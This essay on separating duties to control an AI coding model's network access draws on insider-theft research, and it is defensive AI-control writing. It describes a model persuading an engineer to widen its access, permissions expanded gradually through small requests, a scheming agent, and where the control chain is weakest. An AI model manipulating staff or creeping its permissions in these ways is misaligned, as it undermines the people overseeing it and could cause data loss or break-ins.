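Hoffman and colleagues found that guards committed 41 per cent of insider crimes of all kinds, not only thefts, at guarded non-nuclear sites. Their sample was small and selective, and none of the organisations had security as strict as a nuclear site's, so an employer can't use the figure to estimate how likely a guard is to steal. It does show that hiring guards doesn't remove the problem of trust. Guards could go wherever the valuables were and usually controlled the alarms. One museum's chief of security sent his staff away and took paintings from the building himself.

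Edward Snowden, who took a vast number of secret files from the National Security Agency in 2013, had a similar advantage. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018), he was a systems administrator whose tasks included watching for security weaknesses. He arranged a transfer to a site in Hawaii that hadn't yet installed software to detect unusual activity, and collected the files there with simple tools.

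At an AI company, any exemption from monitoring should need approval from outside the security team and should expire automatically. Hiring decisions should also need outside approval. In one of Hoffman and colleagues' cases, a guard captain at an armoured-car company processed his son's job application under a false name, which hid the son's criminal record, and the two robbed one of the company's vehicles.

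### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a coding model works on a closed network, and an engineer wants to let it download software from one outside site. The table shows how her request moves through a company that has divided the work. It draws on Gardner and colleagues' advice about controlling changes and on the review rules in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

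| Role | Can do alone | Cannot do alone | How a bad decision comes to light, and the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who uses the model | Request access to a named site for a stated task and period | Approve the request or change the network | The permissions owner asks why the task needs the site, and refuses |
| Permissions owner, from another team | Refuse or narrow the request | Widen it or apply it | The reviewer compares the approval with the task and sends it back |
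| Security reviewer, drawn at random after the request | Block the change | Edit it, or choose which requests to review | The auditor repeats a sample of reviews, and the administrator removes any access that fails |
| Administrator | Apply the approved change, or remove access | Apply anything else | The tester finds a route that nobody approved, and the system returns to its last approved settings |
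| Tester | Keep the model on its old permissions until the test passes | Change the network or skip the test | A daily automatic test gives a different result, and the access closes |
| Monitoring analyst | Cut the connection | Restore it, or edit the log | The auditor's own copy of the log shows traffic that the analyst ignored, and the administrator removes the access |
| Auditor, who reports to the board | Read every approval, setting and log | Change any of them | An outside firm repeats part of the audit each year and reports errors to the board |

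If the model has persuaded the engineer to request access to the whole internet, the permissions owner can limit it to one site without having to prove misconduct. If a bribed administrator then opens a second site, the tester may catch it.

The arrangement is weakest when the permissions owner and the reviewer both approve a bad request. The tester checks only that the network matches the approval, so the change passes. The company then depends on the analyst spotting odd traffic, or on the auditor, who may not look until the end of the week. Making the access expire after seven days unless the engineer asks again limits the damage even if nobody notices anything.

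Closing the connection doesn't undo anything the model did while it was open, such as breaking into another system or sending data out. The first trial of any new access should therefore run on machines that hold no weights or customer data, with a low cap on how much data can leave them.

A model or an engineer could also gradually expand the model's permissions through many small requests that each look harmless, so the auditor should compare the model's total permissions with those it had six months earlier. Barrett and colleagues propose a similar check for code written by an AI agent, in which the company searches the agent's whole history for harmful behaviour spread over several changes. They would test the check by planting examples spread over two to five changes, but note that no standard precedent exists for it.

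Seven roles are too many for a small company. It could give testing and auditing to one person, or hire an outside auditor. The person who requests a change, the person who approves it and the person who applies it should stay separate.

### Should people who talk with a model control its permissions?

The engineer in the example knows the model better than anyone else who handles her request. She can tell a real need from a temporary fault, and she may be the first to notice the model behaving oddly. Someone who never uses the model might refuse necessary access or approve any request that sounds technical. Bunn and Glynn saw a similar drawback in separating surveillance staff from everyone else, because people who see only camera feeds may not know enough about a colleague to understand what they are watching.

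The argument against having the engineer who works with a model approve its requests is that long contact gives the model time to influence her. Prisons have the same problem with guards. Before two men escaped from a New York prison in 2015, a guard named Gene Palmer had built a relationship with inmates to get information from them. Bunn and Sagan report that he gave them tools he thought were harmless and passed on hamburger meat in which another employee had hidden more tools. He doesn't seem to have thought he was helping anyone escape. Even if the model doesn't influence her, the engineer has a reason to say yes, because she wants it to finish her task.

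The case against letting an engineer decide on permissions for a model she is working with is stronger when the decision would widen the model's access. She should be free to narrow the permissions or stop the model, and the permissions owner should hear her evidence, but someone else should decide whether to widen access. Barring decision-makers from all contact with models would go too far, and it would be impossible because nearly everyone at an AI company uses models all day. A workable rule is that people don't decide on access for a model they are working with on the task in question.

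Barrett and colleagues propose a similar rule for code. The engineer who instructed an AI agent can't review what it wrote, and the reviewers don't see the agent's explanation on their first reading. Withholding the explanation might make reviewers less accurate, since an honest one helps. They suggest a trial in which only one of two groups of reviewers gets the explanation, to compare how many faults each group catches, but they had not yet gathered the evidence.

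Their proposal is part of a sample safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case concerns a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. When Barrett and colleagues checked the case against the British government's guidance on insider risk, they found that it omitted the agent's possible influence over employees and the chance that the agent might make a malicious employee more skilled.

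The structure of the argument helps explain the gap. The case limits the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to 1 in 10,000. It allots half of that, 1 in 20,000, to harm involving human malice, which it leaves to a separate safety case. The other half covers harm without malice, split equally between an AI that schemes and an AI that makes mistakes. Harm that results when the agent persuades an engineer to loosen a control doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The case assigns harm with several causes to the dominant cause, but Barrett and colleagues concede that they haven't tested this rule on mixed cases.

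The sample safety case protected its reviewers from the agent's explanations but left out the engineer who talks to the agent all day and whoever sets its permissions. This omission is easy to make, but one unfinished, fictional example, written by the people who then criticised it, can't show how often real companies make it. A company can check its own safety case for the same gap by listing everyone the model communicates with and what each of them could change.

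### Speed, morale and the case for technical limits

If an engineer's request has to pass through four people and each takes two hours to get to it, the engineer waits a working day. Hoffman and colleagues warned that beyond a certain point, security gets in the way of the work it is meant to protect. Staff then find ways around it. On a visit to a Russian nuclear institute, Matthew Bunn saw two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, on the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday, work in the next building set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Anyone planning a theft would have known that detection was weaker on Thursdays.

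Bunn and Sagan recommend regularly looking for rules that achieve nothing and abolishing them. They quote an estimate that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. The number is only a guess, but a company that adds seven roles to one kind of request should drop a few other approvals at the same time.

Suspicion also affects morale. Bunn and Glynn think that casino staff who feel constantly watched are probably more willing to steal and less willing to report a weakness. The managers they interviewed doubted that ordinary staff would report anything short of obvious misconduct, although several said anonymous tip lines were among their most productive measures. Drug makers take a friendlier approach and present security as part of protecting the public. That should suit AI researchers better, but it risks too much trust in staff. The drug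 companies' managers relied heavily on professional licences, and Bunn and Glynn point out that licensed doctors and nurses steal drugs too.

Divided permissions are easier to defend to staff than surveillance. An administrator who can't open a network path alone is less useful to a briber or kidnapper. If something goes wrong, a log that nobody can edit will also help clear her.

Money is better spent on technical limits where those limits can be permanent, because software can't be bribed or persuaded. A machine with no network connection, for example, needs no one to review requests for access. But most models need some access to be useful, and that access keeps changing, so somebody must be able to change the limits. Dividing that power among several people also depends on technology. Gardner and colleagues warn that staff can easily get round a separation of duties that exists only as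 a policy.

A company that can't afford every safeguard should start with an independent test of every change to a model's network access, which catches honest mistakes as well as betrayal. Rotating staff is more disruptive and can wait.
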